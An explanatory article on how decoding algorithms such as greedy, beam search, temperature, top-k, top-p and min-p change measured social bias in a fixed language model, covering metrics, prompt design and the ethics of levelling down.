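# Comparing Bias Across Decoding Algorithms in the Same Language Model: Methods, Metrics and Limits

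## How decoding can change the bias of a text while the model stays the same

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given an opening such as "The woman worked as a", it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one and are called the next-token distribution. A separate procedure, the decoding algorithm, picks one token and appends it to the opening. The model then computes a new distribution for the longer opening, and the cycle repeats until the text ends. Changing the decoding algorithm changes how tokens are picked, but not the model's parameters or the distribution it computes for a given opening.

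Decoding affects how a text portrays people. After an opening that mentions a social group, a model may put most of its probability on harmless continuations and some on demeaning ones, and the decoding algorithm determines how often each kind appears. Research on generated text calls such differences between groups bias. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Societal Biases in Language Generation* that the field defines bias loosely, as inequality between demographic groups, and measures it through proxies such as the emotional tone of the text. For years these studies paid little attention to decoding. Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) surveyed earlier evaluations in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* and found that most had used their software's default or picked an algorithm without much discussion, and that some had left out the details.

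### From probabilities to text

Write P(v) for the probability that the model gives to token v at the current position. The model first computes a raw score z(v), called a logit, for each token, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

The exponential is never zero, so every token has a nonzero probability, however absurd it would be in context. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

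A real distribution helps to distinguish the algorithms. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) prints one for the next word of a fantasy story that breaks off at "The battle that ensued". The model assigns 70.3% to "was", 9.5% to "lasted", 6.2% to "between", 4.5% to "left" and 3.2% to "would", and spreads the remainder over the rest of the vocabulary.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time:

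next token = the v with the largest P(v).

Greedy decoding always picks "was" here. It involves no chance, so each prompt has exactly one output. It also looks only one token ahead, and Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) point out in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* that choosing the most probable token at each step is not guaranteed to produce the most probable text.

Beam search tries to come closer. It keeps b partial texts at once, extends each by every possible token, and retains the b extensions with the highest score, where

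score(x₁ … xₙ) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁).

Beam search returns the best complete text it has found. With a beam width of b = 1, it is the same as greedy decoding. It works well in translation, where the source text narrows down the answer, but badly in free composition. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) tested GPT-2 Large, OpenAI's 2019 model, on continuing a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with b = 32 repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

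Sampling chooses the next token by chance. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as the token's probability. The token whose piece the dart hits comes next. In the battle example, "was" comes up about seven times in ten. Most of the remaining algorithms change the lengths of the pieces before the throw.

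Temperature, written T, rescales all of them:

Q(v) = P(v)^(1/T) / Σ P(u)^(1/T).

Q is the distribution from which the algorithm draws. Temperature changes the ratios between token probabilities in Q. At T = 1, "was" is 7.4 times as likely as "lasted". At T = 0.5 the ratio rises to 7.4 squared, about 55, and at T = 3 it falls to the cube root of 7.4, a little under 2. No temperature above zero removes a token, but as T approaches zero the procedure turns into greedy decoding, and as T grows without limit all tokens become equally likely.

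Truncation does remove tokens. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) writes the common truncation methods in a single form, as rules that define an active set A of tokens still in play. The algorithm sets every other token to zero and stretches the survivors back to a total of one:

Q(v) = P(v) / Σ P(u), summing over the tokens u in A, if v is in A; otherwise Q(v) = 0.

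The methods then differ only in the choice of A:

- top-k: A = the k tokens with the largest P(v);
- top-p, also called nucleus sampling: A = the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p;
- min-p: A = every token with P(v) ≥ m × P(top), where P(top) is the probability of the most probable token and m is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets.

| Setting, applied to "The battle that ensued" | Tokens in play | "was" | "lasted" |
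|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, T = 1 | all | 70.3% | 9.5% |
| Greedy | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| T = 3 | all | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 3 | 81.7% | 11.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 4 | 77.7% | 10.5% |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% |

Truncation is meant to exclude the very unlikely words at the far end of the distribution. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), an early paper to use top-k sampling (with k = 10), adopted it because fully random sampling lets in these words, and a model that wasn't trained on mistakes like these continues badly from them. According to Aboulalaâ, if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. In the unicorn test, Holtzman and colleagues got incoherent prose about "Bolivian Cavalleros" from untruncated sampling.

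Top-p and min-p adjust how many words they keep according to how certain the model is, while top-k always keeps the same number. Nguyen and colleagues give a second opening, about rainbows and the refraction of light, after which the model assigns "light" a probability of 98.3%. Top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1 then keep only that word, while top-k with k = 3 also keeps two others. The two adaptive methods differ more at high temperature. At T = 3, the probability of "light" drops to 34.4%. Top-p needs many unlikely words to reach its fixed total, so "light" rises only to 38.2%. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", which raises "light" to 80.9%.

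Users often combine these steps, conventionally applying temperature before truncation. A comparison therefore has to report the whole combination, since top-p with p = 0.9 is a different decoding setting at temperature 1 than at temperature 0.7. Published settings are incomplete even for widely used systems. Aboulalaâ reports that DeepSeek documents T = 0.6 and p = 0.95, that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose what their chat products use, and that several leading models now accept only the default sampling parameters.

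### Measuring bias in four steps

The usual way to measure bias in generated text goes back to *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019). The researcher writes demographic prompts, which are text openings that name or imply a social group, and the model continues them. A scorer then labels each continuation as negative or not, and the researcher compares the results across groups.

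Sheng and colleagues wrote ten templates with a blank for the person, five about occupations ("XYZ worked as") and five about reputation ("XYZ was known for"). They filled the blank with six descriptions: woman, man, Black person, White person, gay person and straight person. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, a difference between two groups' continuations must come from the words that name the group. They collected 500 continuations from a small version of GPT-2 for each group and each type of template. They scored the text with VADER, a rule-based program that rates emotional tone, and with their own classifier, which rates regard, or how favourably the text presents the person it mentions. They also print examples from a larger GPT-2, in which the man worked as "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart" and the woman as "a prostitute under the name of Hariya".

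The procedure has changed little since. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) applies it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. It uses two types of template, with five templates of each type, and generates 100 continuations for each template and each of six groups, which gives 6,000 texts per condition. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) replaces the handmade templates with 1,000 sentence beginnings from BOLD, a collection drawn from Wikipedia, and runs three scorers on the results.

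To study decoding, a researcher repeats all four steps with the same model, prompts and scorer, changing only the decoding setting. Dhamala and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an open model similar in design to GPT-3. They tested nine top-p values from 0.1 to 0.9, six temperatures from 0.4 to 0.9 and ten top-k values from 10 to 2,000. At each value, they generated 100 texts per prompt, cut each text to a single sentence, and recorded the proportion of each group's sentences that scored negative. That proportion is the group's level, and the difference between two groups' levels is the gap.

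### A toy example with two continuations

Arithmetic alone shows that decoding must change these numbers, but the direction of the change is not fixed. In a toy example with invented probabilities, a prompt has only two possible continuations, one negative and one not. The model gives the negative one a probability of 0.30 when the prompt names group A and 0.20 when it names group B.

With two possible continuations, temperature T changes the odds of the negative one (its probability divided by the other's) from o to o^(1/T). For group A, the odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. At T = 0.5 they become 0.43 squared, or 0.18, which corresponds to a probability of 0.155. The same calculation lowers group B's probability from 0.20 to 0.059. The table adds a second prompt, for which the model gives the negative continuation a probability of 0.60 for group A and 0.40 for group B.

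| Decoding setting | First prompt: A | B | Gap | Second prompt: A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, T = 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.096 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| T = 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-p, p = 0.75 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Greedy decoding looks ideal on the first prompt, where the harmless continuation is more probable for both groups and is therefore always chosen. On the second prompt it gives the worst possible result, because the negative continuation has a probability above one half for group A and below one half for group B. Every text about group A is then negative and no text about group B is, so the gap grows from 0.20 in the model to 1 in the output. Lowering the temperature has a similar but weaker effect.

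Truncation can also produce a gap, but through a different mechanism. On the first prompt, top-p at 0.75 leaves group A unchanged and reduces group B's negative continuation to zero. The harmless continuation has probability 0.70 for group A, which is below the threshold, so top-p keeps the negative one too. For group B the harmless continuation has probability 0.80, so top-p keeps only that one. Top-p would remove the negative continuation for both groups at 0.65 and keep it for both at 0.85, so as p rises the gap jumps from 0 to 0.30 and then drops abruptly to 0.10. Min-p behaves the same way. At m = 0.3 the minimum probability is 0.21 for group A and 0.24 for group B, and only group A's negative continuation exceeds it.

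A gap of zero can also mean opposite things. If the model gives the negative continuation a probability of 0.80 for group A and 0.70 for group B, greedy decoding again closes the gap, this time by making every text about either group negative. The gap can also change direction as the temperature falls. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, it grows from 0.10 at T = 1 to 0.18 at T = 0.5 and 0.23 at T = 0.25, then shrinks, reaching zero under greedy decoding.

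Sharpening the distribution therefore produces more negative continuations when the negative continuation is the most probable one, and fewer when it isn't. No decoding algorithm can be the less biased one for every prompt, and whether a benchmark average over hundreds of prompts shows bias rising or falling depends on which prompts it includes.

Dhamala and colleagues show a similar effect in real continuations of the same prompts at different values of p. At 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding because one or two tokens usually reach the threshold, "the woman worked as a" led to "prostitute for a year before she was arrested", while the man became a mechanic. At 0.8 the woman was a social worker and the man a lab technician. For "the muslim man was regarded as", the lower value gave the more favourable text, with a positive but repetitive continuation at 0.1 and "a blasphemer and a hypocrite"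 at 0.7. These are single texts chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often such outputs occur. Machine translation gives firmer evidence because the majority option is known. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) found that beam search favoured the more common pronouns in both German and English output. It raised the share of female pronouns in German, where "sie" is more common because it can mean "she", "they" or "you", and tilted English output towards male pronouns, which were more common in that training data. For program code, *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that no single temperature minimised bias across its four models.

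Unlike the toy example, real continuations consist of many tokens. Temperature acts on each token in turn, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that this is not equivalent to applying it to the whole text. Its example uses texts of two tokens, with relative weights of 0.40 for "ab", 0.25 each for "ba" and "bb", and zero for "aa". Suppose that "ab" is the negative text. Although it is the most probable of the four, greedy decoding never produces it, because the first token "b" has a combined weight of 0.50 against 0.40 for "a". Beam search with b = 2 keeps both first tokens and returns "ab" every time. Plain sampling produces it in 44% of cases. Setting T = 0.5 lowers that to 39%, whereas squaring the weights of the whole texts would have raised it to 56%. A low temperature may therefore make a demeaning remark that the model can phrase in only one way less likely, and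 harmless remarks that it can phrase in several ways more likely. The rule about the most probable continuation holds for each token choice, but it holds for a whole text only when a single token choice determines the outcome.

### Reference sampling as the baseline

Every row of the toy table makes a comparison with reference sampling, which is sampling at temperature 1 with no truncation. The literature also calls it pure or ancestral sampling. In a model that generates text from left to right, it is the only one of these settings that draws exactly from the model's distribution over whole texts. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so drawing each token from its own distribution produces each text with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Aboulalaâ therefore recommends reference sampling for studying the model itself.

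This baseline lets bias researchers separate the effect of the model from the effect of decoding. The gap measured under reference sampling comes from the model, apart from the noise of a finite sample, and any change in the gap under another setting comes from the decoding. Without it, a study that compares top-k with beam search can show that the gap is larger under top-k, but not whether top-k widened the model's gap or beam search narrowed it. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Who Gets Unmasked?* between what they call the model's belief, for example its probability that a manager in a story is a woman, and a sampler's amplification of that belief.

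Reference sampling is the right baseline for measuring the effect of decoding, but it isn't neutral or fair. The model's own distribution may be heavily stereotyped, and reference sampling would reproduce those stereotypes at full strength. It also produces the incoherent text that led people to use truncation. Aboulalaâ interprets truncation as a correction for errors in the tail of the model's distribution. On that view, some of the negative text under reference sampling reflects those errors more than anything the model learned about a group.

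The exactness also depends on writing from left to right. Diffusion language models start with blank positions and fill them in over several rounds, in an order set by the sampler. Che and colleagues show that the default sampler of LLaDA, one such model, tends to keep a drawn token only if the model gave it a high probability. This puts minority options at a disadvantage even at temperature 1.

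## Choosing what to measure

Researchers have to reduce the thousands of labelled texts from a bias test to a few numbers, and their choice of numbers can reverse the conclusion about which decoding setting is better. When Dhamala and colleagues raised the temperature of GPT-2, negative text became more common for both women and men, but the gap between the two groups narrowed.

### Level, gap and ratio

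Write L(g) for the level of group g:

L(g) = continuations about g with the bad label / all continuations about g.

Two groups A and B then have a gap, L(A) − L(B), and a ratio, L(A) / L(B). The effect of decoding on the gap is the change in gap, which statisticians call the group-by-decoder interaction:

change in gap = [L(A) − L(B)] under one setting − [L(A) − L(B)] under the other.

In the GPT-2 case the bad label is negative regard.

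| GPT-2, negative regard | Women | Men | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature | 15.6% | 26.6% | 11.0 points | 1.71 |
| Higher temperature | 28.1% | 32.9% | 4.8 points | 1.17 |

The gap changed by −6.2 points, so the disparity fell by more than half. It fell because treatment worsened more for women, the better-treated group, whose level rose by 12.5 points, compared with 6.3 for men. The same thing happened in GPT-Neo when Dhamala and colleagues raised p in top-p sampling. Negative regard rose from 14.2% to 34.9% for Christians and from 37.6% to 45.5% for atheists, which cut the gap from 23.4 points to 10.6.

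Each of these numbers is incomplete on its own. A level describes only one group. A gap doesn't show how high the levels are, so 1% and 5.8% give the same gap as 28.1% and 32.9%. A ratio can make a small difference between rare events look large, since levels of 0.1% and 0.3% give a ratio of 3. The ratio also depends on which label the researcher counts. At the lower temperature, 84.4% of the texts about women and 73.4% of those about men were free of negative regard, a ratio of only 1.15, although the gap is 11 points either way.

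The gap and the ratio can also move in opposite directions. In the first prompt of the earlier toy example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 shrank the gap slightly but raised the ratio from 1.5 to 2.6.

All three numbers are averages over prompts, so they can hide opposite effects. In their 2019 experiment with GPT-2, Sheng and colleagues found more negative text about men than about women after prompts about reputation, and the reverse after prompts about occupation. Pooling the two kinds of prompt partly cancels these gaps.

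For more than two groups, Dhamala and colleagues average the gaps between all pairs:

mean pairwise gap = average of |L(i) − L(j)| over every pair of groups i and j.

The metric uses absolute differences, so it stays the same if two groups swap levels. With exactly three groups, it also doesn't depend on where the middle group falls. The two smaller gaps always add up to the largest, so the mean is two-thirds of the distance between the highest and lowest levels. Levels of 10%, 20% and 30% give 13.3 points, and so do levels of 10%, 10% and 30%, where only one group differs from the others. This limitation applies to race, religion and sexual orientation, which each have three groups in this study.

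### The worst of several samples

Toxicity research often asks how bad the worst text is when a user draws several. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took sentence openings from web pages and drew n = 25 continuations of each. They scored the continuations with Perspective, a commercial tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1, and reported two quantities:

expected maximum toxicity = average over prompts of the highest score among the n continuations;

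probability of at least one toxic text = share of prompts for which at least one of the n continuations scores 0.5 or more.

For GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, the expected maximum toxicity was 0.51 and the probability of generating at least one toxic text was 0.48. Gehman and colleagues treat a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic. A high expected maximum therefore means that Perspective rated some text as almost certainly toxic, not necessarily that the text was especially vicious.

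Both quantities grow with n, as *Aya Model* (2024) notes. When GPT-2 generated text without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100. Results with different n are therefore not comparable, and some studies use a small n. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), for example, draws only ten texts. Even within one study, n can vary. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 texts per prompt for most of their detoxification methods but only ten for PPLM, a slow method that uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes. PPLM had the lowest probability of a toxic text on non-toxic prompts, 0.17 against 0.23 for the next-best method. If the 0.17 is based on ten texts, the value for 25 could be as high as 0.37.

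For decoding research the more serious trouble is that these measures mix toxicity with variety. If a prompt leads to toxic text with probability q and the draws are independent, then

probability of at least one toxic text in n draws = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4.2% of GPT-2's texts crossed the 0.5 toxicity threshold. If every prompt carried that same risk, 35% of prompts would yield at least one toxic text within ten draws, and 66% would within 25. If instead 4.2% of prompts always led to toxic text and the others never did, the share would stay at 4.2% however many draws were taken. Greedy decoding always fits the second case because it has only one output per prompt. Greedy decoding and sampling could therefore both produce toxic text 4.2% of the time, yet score 4.2% and 66% on the share of prompts that yield at least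 one toxic text in 25 draws.

Metric names also need care. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) uses "toxic fraction" for the level and "toxicity probability" for the chance of at least one toxic text. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes toxicity probability as an average score, but its figures fit only the older definition. It reports a toxicity probability of 98.41% and an expected maximum of 0.84 for Gemma 7B on toxic prompts, and an average score can't exceed the average maximum.

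### Distances between distributions of scores

Measuring a level requires a threshold, and the choice of threshold affects the gap between groups. Suppose a sentiment scorer that runs from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) gives three texts about group A scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and three texts about group B scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, one of A's texts is positive and two of B's are, a gap of 33 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.35, each group has two positive texts and the gap is zero.

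Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, avoid the choice by averaging over all thresholds. The result is the Wasserstein-1 distance:

W₁(A, B) = average, over thresholds τ from 0 to 1, of |share of A's scores above τ − share of B's scores above τ|.

In the example, the shares differ by one third when τ lies between 0.2 and 0.3 or between 0.4 and 0.6, and agree everywhere else. These intervals have a total length of 0.3, so W₁ = 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. When the samples are of equal size, W₁ can also be found by sorting both lists, pairing the scores in order and averaging the differences. Here the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1. The distance is the average amount each score would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's.

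The Wasserstein-1 distance (W₁) can detect differences that a comparison of averages would miss. If every text about one group scores 0.5, while half the texts about another group score 0 and half score 1, the averages are equal but W₁ is 0.5. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues used the largest GPT-2 to generate 1,000 continuations about an accountant and 1,000 about a baker. The continuations about the baker were more positive, and the distance between the two score distributions was 0.13.

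They build two summary measures from it:

individual fairness = average of W₁ over every template and every pair of groups, comparing scores on the same template;

group fairness = average over groups of W₁ between that group's scores on all templates and everybody's scores on all templates.

Lower values are fairer on both the individual and group measures. The two give different results when a bias changes direction between templates. Suppose group A always scores 0.7 and group B 0.4 on one template, and the reverse on another. The individual measure is 0.3. After pooling the templates, the two groups have identical scores, so the group measure is 0.

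Neither measure records which group is described less favorably, or whether the texts are pleasant. Huang and colleagues point out that a model that ignores the group word and writes the same continuation for every group would be completely fair by their definition. A decoding setting that returns one stock sentence for every group therefore gets a perfect score, even if the sentence is an insult. Distances also depend on the scale of the scores. Scores from −1 to 1, as in the VADER sentiment program, give distances twice as large as the same scores rescaled to 0 to 1. Because a distance can't be negative, sampling noise alone pushes it above zero.

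Sheng and colleagues' 2021 survey raises the broader objection that a single value for bias can hide historical inequalities between groups. A study can address this by reporting each group's levels alongside the distance between them.

### Counting words and characters

The measures so far need a prompt that names a group and a scorer that judges the continuation. Two others look at what the text contains. The gendered-word co-occurrence score, which Bordia and Bowman proposed in 2019, measures how strongly ordinary words cluster around one gender. In the version that Sheng and colleagues use,

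co-occurrence score = average over all non-gendered words w of |log(P(w | female words) / P(w | male words))|.

Here P(w | female words) is the probability of finding w within 20 words of a term such as "she" or "mother". A word equally likely near both sets contributes 0, and a word three times as likely near one set as near the other contributes log 3, about 1.1. The formula treats all words alike, so "pregnant" counts as much as "hysterical". Sheng and colleagues criticize such measures more generally for capturing differences in vocabulary whether or not they do any harm. Rare words also weigh heavily, because one or two chance appearances can produce an extreme ratio.

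The share of characters suits stories and other open prompts that leave the group unspecified:

share of group g = characters who belong to g / all characters whose group the text reveals.

This measure covers who appears but not how they are portrayed, so a collection with equal numbers of women and men could still show every woman as a secretary. It also needs a target, which could be equal numbers, the proportion in the population, or the model's own share under reference sampling. The last is the natural choice for isolating the effect of decoding. Suppose that a model makes a manager a woman with probability 0.4, and that a single token determines the manager's gender. Reference sampling then gives 40% women and greedy decoding gives none. A regard scorer would miss this difference if the stories portrayed every manager favorably.

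### Sentiment, regard and toxicity

Levels, gaps and distances all depend on what the scorer is meant to detect. Sentiment is the tone of the whole text, while regard is only how the text portrays the person or group it mentions. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

The first three sentences in the table come from Sheng and colleagues, who use XYZ in place of the group's name. The last is invented. The toxicity column is based on Perspective's definition, not on scores from the tool.

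| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard for XYZ | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy. | positive | negative | low: no insult to the reader or anyone else |
| XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone. | negative | positive | low |
| XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years. | neutral | negative | low |
| XYZ was a damn good surgeon. | positive | positive | debatable: a compliment with a swearword |

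Two popular sentiment programs both rated the third sentence "neutral". Sentiment is a poor measure of bias about occupations because a sentence can assign someone a despised job in factual language. Sheng and colleagues asked people to label the same sentences for sentiment and regard, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of labels put the texts in the same order. It was 0.95 for sentences about reputation and 0.70 for sentences about occupation. Their regard classifier also showed wider gaps in negative text than their sentiment scorer did, so a study of jobs that relies on sentiment may understate the bias.

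Toxicity scores miss most of this bias. A model could make every Black character a criminal in civil prose and still pass a toxicity test. Gehman and colleagues also cite evidence that detectors overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man" because they contain an identity word. This error comes from the detector rather than the definition of toxicity, but it affects some groups more than others, so it can by itself create a gap between their scores.

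### Levelling down

Even with the scorer settled, no formula can determine whether the smaller gap in the GPT-2 case is an improvement, since it arose because the better-treated group did worse. Parfit (1997) discusses the same problem in *Equality and Priority*, where he imagines a natural disaster that leaves the better-off as badly off as everyone else. Anyone who holds that inequality is bad in itself has to say that this disaster is in one way a change for the better, although it benefits nobody. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. The higher temperature in GPT-2 is worse than Parfit's disaster because it also increased the negative text about men, who already had more of it.

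Egalitarians have several replies. Most of them also care how well off people are, so they can call the disaster better in one respect but much worse overall. In Parfit's illustration, such a person prefers a world with half the people at 199 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 150, but prefers everyone at 150 to half at 101 and half at 200. Temkin, a leading defender of the view that inequality is bad in itself, challenges the objection's assumption that a change can't be good in any way unless it is good for someone.

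Others think the wrong lies in how people are treated. On the view that Parfit calls deontic, inequality is objectionable when somebody unjustly produces it, so there is nothing to welcome in a natural disaster that reduces inequality by harming the better off. A company that picks a decoding setting is producing the inequality, so the complaint applies to it. In a related tradition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) calls relational, the aim is a society without ranks of superior and inferior people. Software that demeans one group and spares another marks the first as inferior. If it becomes equally rude to everybody, this complaint loses force, even though the software has got worse.

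Putting a price on equality shows how far these replies can go. Let a study score each setting by

badness = average level + λ × gap,

where λ is the weight on equality. Between the two GPT-2 settings the average level rises from 21.1% to 30.5%, which is 9.4 points, and the gap falls by 6.2. The higher temperature wins only if λ is above 9.4/6.2, or about 1.5. But once λ exceeds 0.5, the score improves whenever the model writes more negative text about the better-treated group and leaves the other group alone, as long as a gap remains. So calling the GPT-2 change an overall improvement takes three times the weight at which pure levelling down already counts as progress. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues along similar lines that the objection limits how much weight inequality can have, given a certain way of measuring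 it, even for people who also value well-being.

The objection assumes that nobody gains, which is false for some uses of generated text. If a model writes reference letters for people competing for a fixed number of jobs, making the favoured group's letters less glowing improves the other group's chances, because the gap itself was harming them. This doesn't hold for insults, since a woman who reads a demeaning text about women gains nothing when men are demeaned more often too.

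*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) discusses two fairness rules that block levelling down. One sets a maximum level of harm that no group may exceed, and the other minimises harm to the worst-off group. A rule that includes a minimum standard does not necessarily block levelling down. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) shows that if a rule requires an equal share of each group to reach the standard, a system can satisfy it by lowering the share in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a separate baseline for each group, so that the better-off group can't be made worse off. Reference sampling is an obvious baseline for decoding research. A study could rule out any setting that raises any group's level of harm above its value under reference sampling, and compare gaps only among the remaining settings.

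### Stating the harm first

The letters and the insults need different measures, so researchers should name the harm they are studying and then choose a quantity that tracks it. Sheng and colleagues found in their survey that few studies of generated text engage seriously with the harms that motivate them, and proposed basing measures on those harms.

| Harm | Quantity that tracks it | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
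| Readers meet demeaning text about their own group | level for each group, above all the highest one | regard |
| A user who draws many texts meets abuse | probability of at least one toxic text, with n set to realistic use | toxicity |
| Generated letters put some applicants at a disadvantage | gap on each template, with its sign | regard, or a rating of the letter's strength |
| A group disappears from stories | share of characters, compared with reference sampling | a count of characters |

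Researchers need to choose what to measure before they generate any text. Dhamala and colleagues ran 25 values of their decoding parameters on each model. With that many settings, three scorers and half a dozen formulas, a researcher who chooses afterwards will almost always find a number that improved. Sheng and colleagues recommend using several measures, since each covers only part of the problem. A study can still do this if it names one main measure in advance and presents the others as secondary. It should also report every group's level under every setting, because readers can calculate gaps, ratios and pairwise means from the levels, but not the reverse.

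## Building the prompt set and the grid of decoding settings

After choosing a measure, a researcher still has to choose the prompts and the decoding settings. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, kept GPT-2 fixed and varied the prompts, the length, the temperature and the selection of samples. For each group they averaged the toxicity scores of 20 continuations per prompt, then divided one group's average by the other's. With one set of prompts and ten-token continuations, texts about women scored 27% higher for toxicity than texts about men. With another set, the difference was 7%.

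### Templates, natural openings and toxic openings

The 27% comes from HONEST, a collection of short templates about gender such as "The woman is the most". Like Sheng and colleagues' 2019 templates, these change only the word for the group, so the cause of a gap is easy to identify. But their range is narrow, and a handful of sentences written by researchers may bring out the stereotypes the researchers had in mind and miss others.

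Because of that worry, *BOLD* (Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, 2021) takes its openings from Wikipedia instead. It has 23,679 of them, covering 43 groups defined by profession, gender, race, religion or political ideology. Each is six to nine words long and mentions a person or group, as in "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the". The 7% difference came from this set.

Natural openings differ between groups in more than the group's name. The opening about Islam leads towards doctrine, while "Many even attribute Christianity for being" leads towards credit or blame. The BOLD team limited some of these differences by using only actors in the gender prompts, so that the women and men share a profession. Before scoring, they also replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of religions with "XYZ", so that the names themselves couldn't affect the scores. They acknowledge that other words in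 a prompt may still hint at the group.

If the openings aren't matched across groups, decoding can appear to widen a bias that the model doesn't have. Suppose a harsh opening leads to negative text with probability 0.60 and a mild one with probability 0.20, whichever group it names. Suppose also that three quarters of group A's openings are harsh, but only one quarter of group B's are.

| Decoding setting | A | B | Gap |
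|---|---|---|---|
| Reference sampling | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.534 | 0.217 | 0.317 |
| Greedy | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Greedy decoding more than doubles the gap, even though the group's name has no effect on the model. If both groups had the same openings, every gap in the table would be zero, so each group should appear in the same templates. Some natural openings work as templates, since any religion fits into "As a religion, ... emphasizes the". Openings about real people, such as "It wasn't until 1962 that Alice Faye", are unsuitable because changing the name also changes the facts.

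Gehman and colleagues selected the web sentences in RealToxicityPrompts to cover the range from harmless to toxic. Toxic openings produce more toxic text, so a study can detect changes in the level of toxicity with fewer samples. But the openings aren't matched across groups, so they're unsuitable for measuring gaps between groups. If the toy example generalizes, lowering the temperature could raise toxicity after toxic openings and reduce it after harmless ones, so a study should report the two separately.

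All these designs share the weakness that a continuation can be toxic without demeaning the group in the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues show a continuation of "the ladies should know how to" that insults an unnamed "he". They recommend adding prompts that put the attribute before the group, such as "Math is difficult for", and counting the gendered words that follow. Such prompts suit measures based on who appears in a text.

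The choice of prompts can also change the apparent effect of decoding. Akyürek and colleagues ran the BOLD and HONEST prompts on GPT-3 with 30-token continuations. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 left the ratio of women's to men's toxicity almost unchanged on BOLD (1.62 and 1.61) but raised it from 1.31 to 1.88 on HONEST. The size of that rise is uncertain because they drew only five continuations per prompt, and a second toxicity scorer showed a smaller rise, from 1.29 to 1.36. A study of decoding should still use at least two prompt sets and report them separately, because an average can hide differences between them.

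### Sweeping the decoding settings

Comparing top-p at 0.9 with top-k at 40 tests two settings and gives little evidence about the algorithms in general. The parameters have no common scale because p is a share of probability and k is a number of tokens. Either algorithm can come close to greedy decoding or to reference sampling, depending on the value of its parameter.

Garces Arias, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Decoded*, measured how strongly each value acts. They generated 2.2 million continuations of 256 tokens from seven models, using openings from news, Wikipedia and fiction. One of their measures is diversity, which is low when a text repeats itself:

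diversity = 100 × the product, for n = 2, 3 and 4, of (distinct runs of n tokens / all runs of n tokens).

| Algorithm | Diversity at each value |
|---|---|
| Beam search, by number of beams | 3: 12.8; 50: 6.2 |
| Top-k | 1: 10.1; 3: 50.0; 5: 65.7; 10: 77.1; 50: 79.9 |
| Top-p | 0.6: 46.7; 0.8: 74.5; 0.9: 84.1; 0.95: 87.6 |
| Temperature | 0.3: 17.2; 0.7: 66.1; 0.9: 88.4; 1: 93.3 |
| Human text | 93.3 |

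The table can help researchers decide how to space the values in a grid. Diversity rises by 40 points between k = 1 and k = 3, but by less than three between k = 10 and k = 50. The 2022 decoding study of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo used ten values of k from 10 to 2,000, so it probably missed the range in which top-k changes text the most. A short pilot run can show where diversity changes most, and the researcher can then place more values there.

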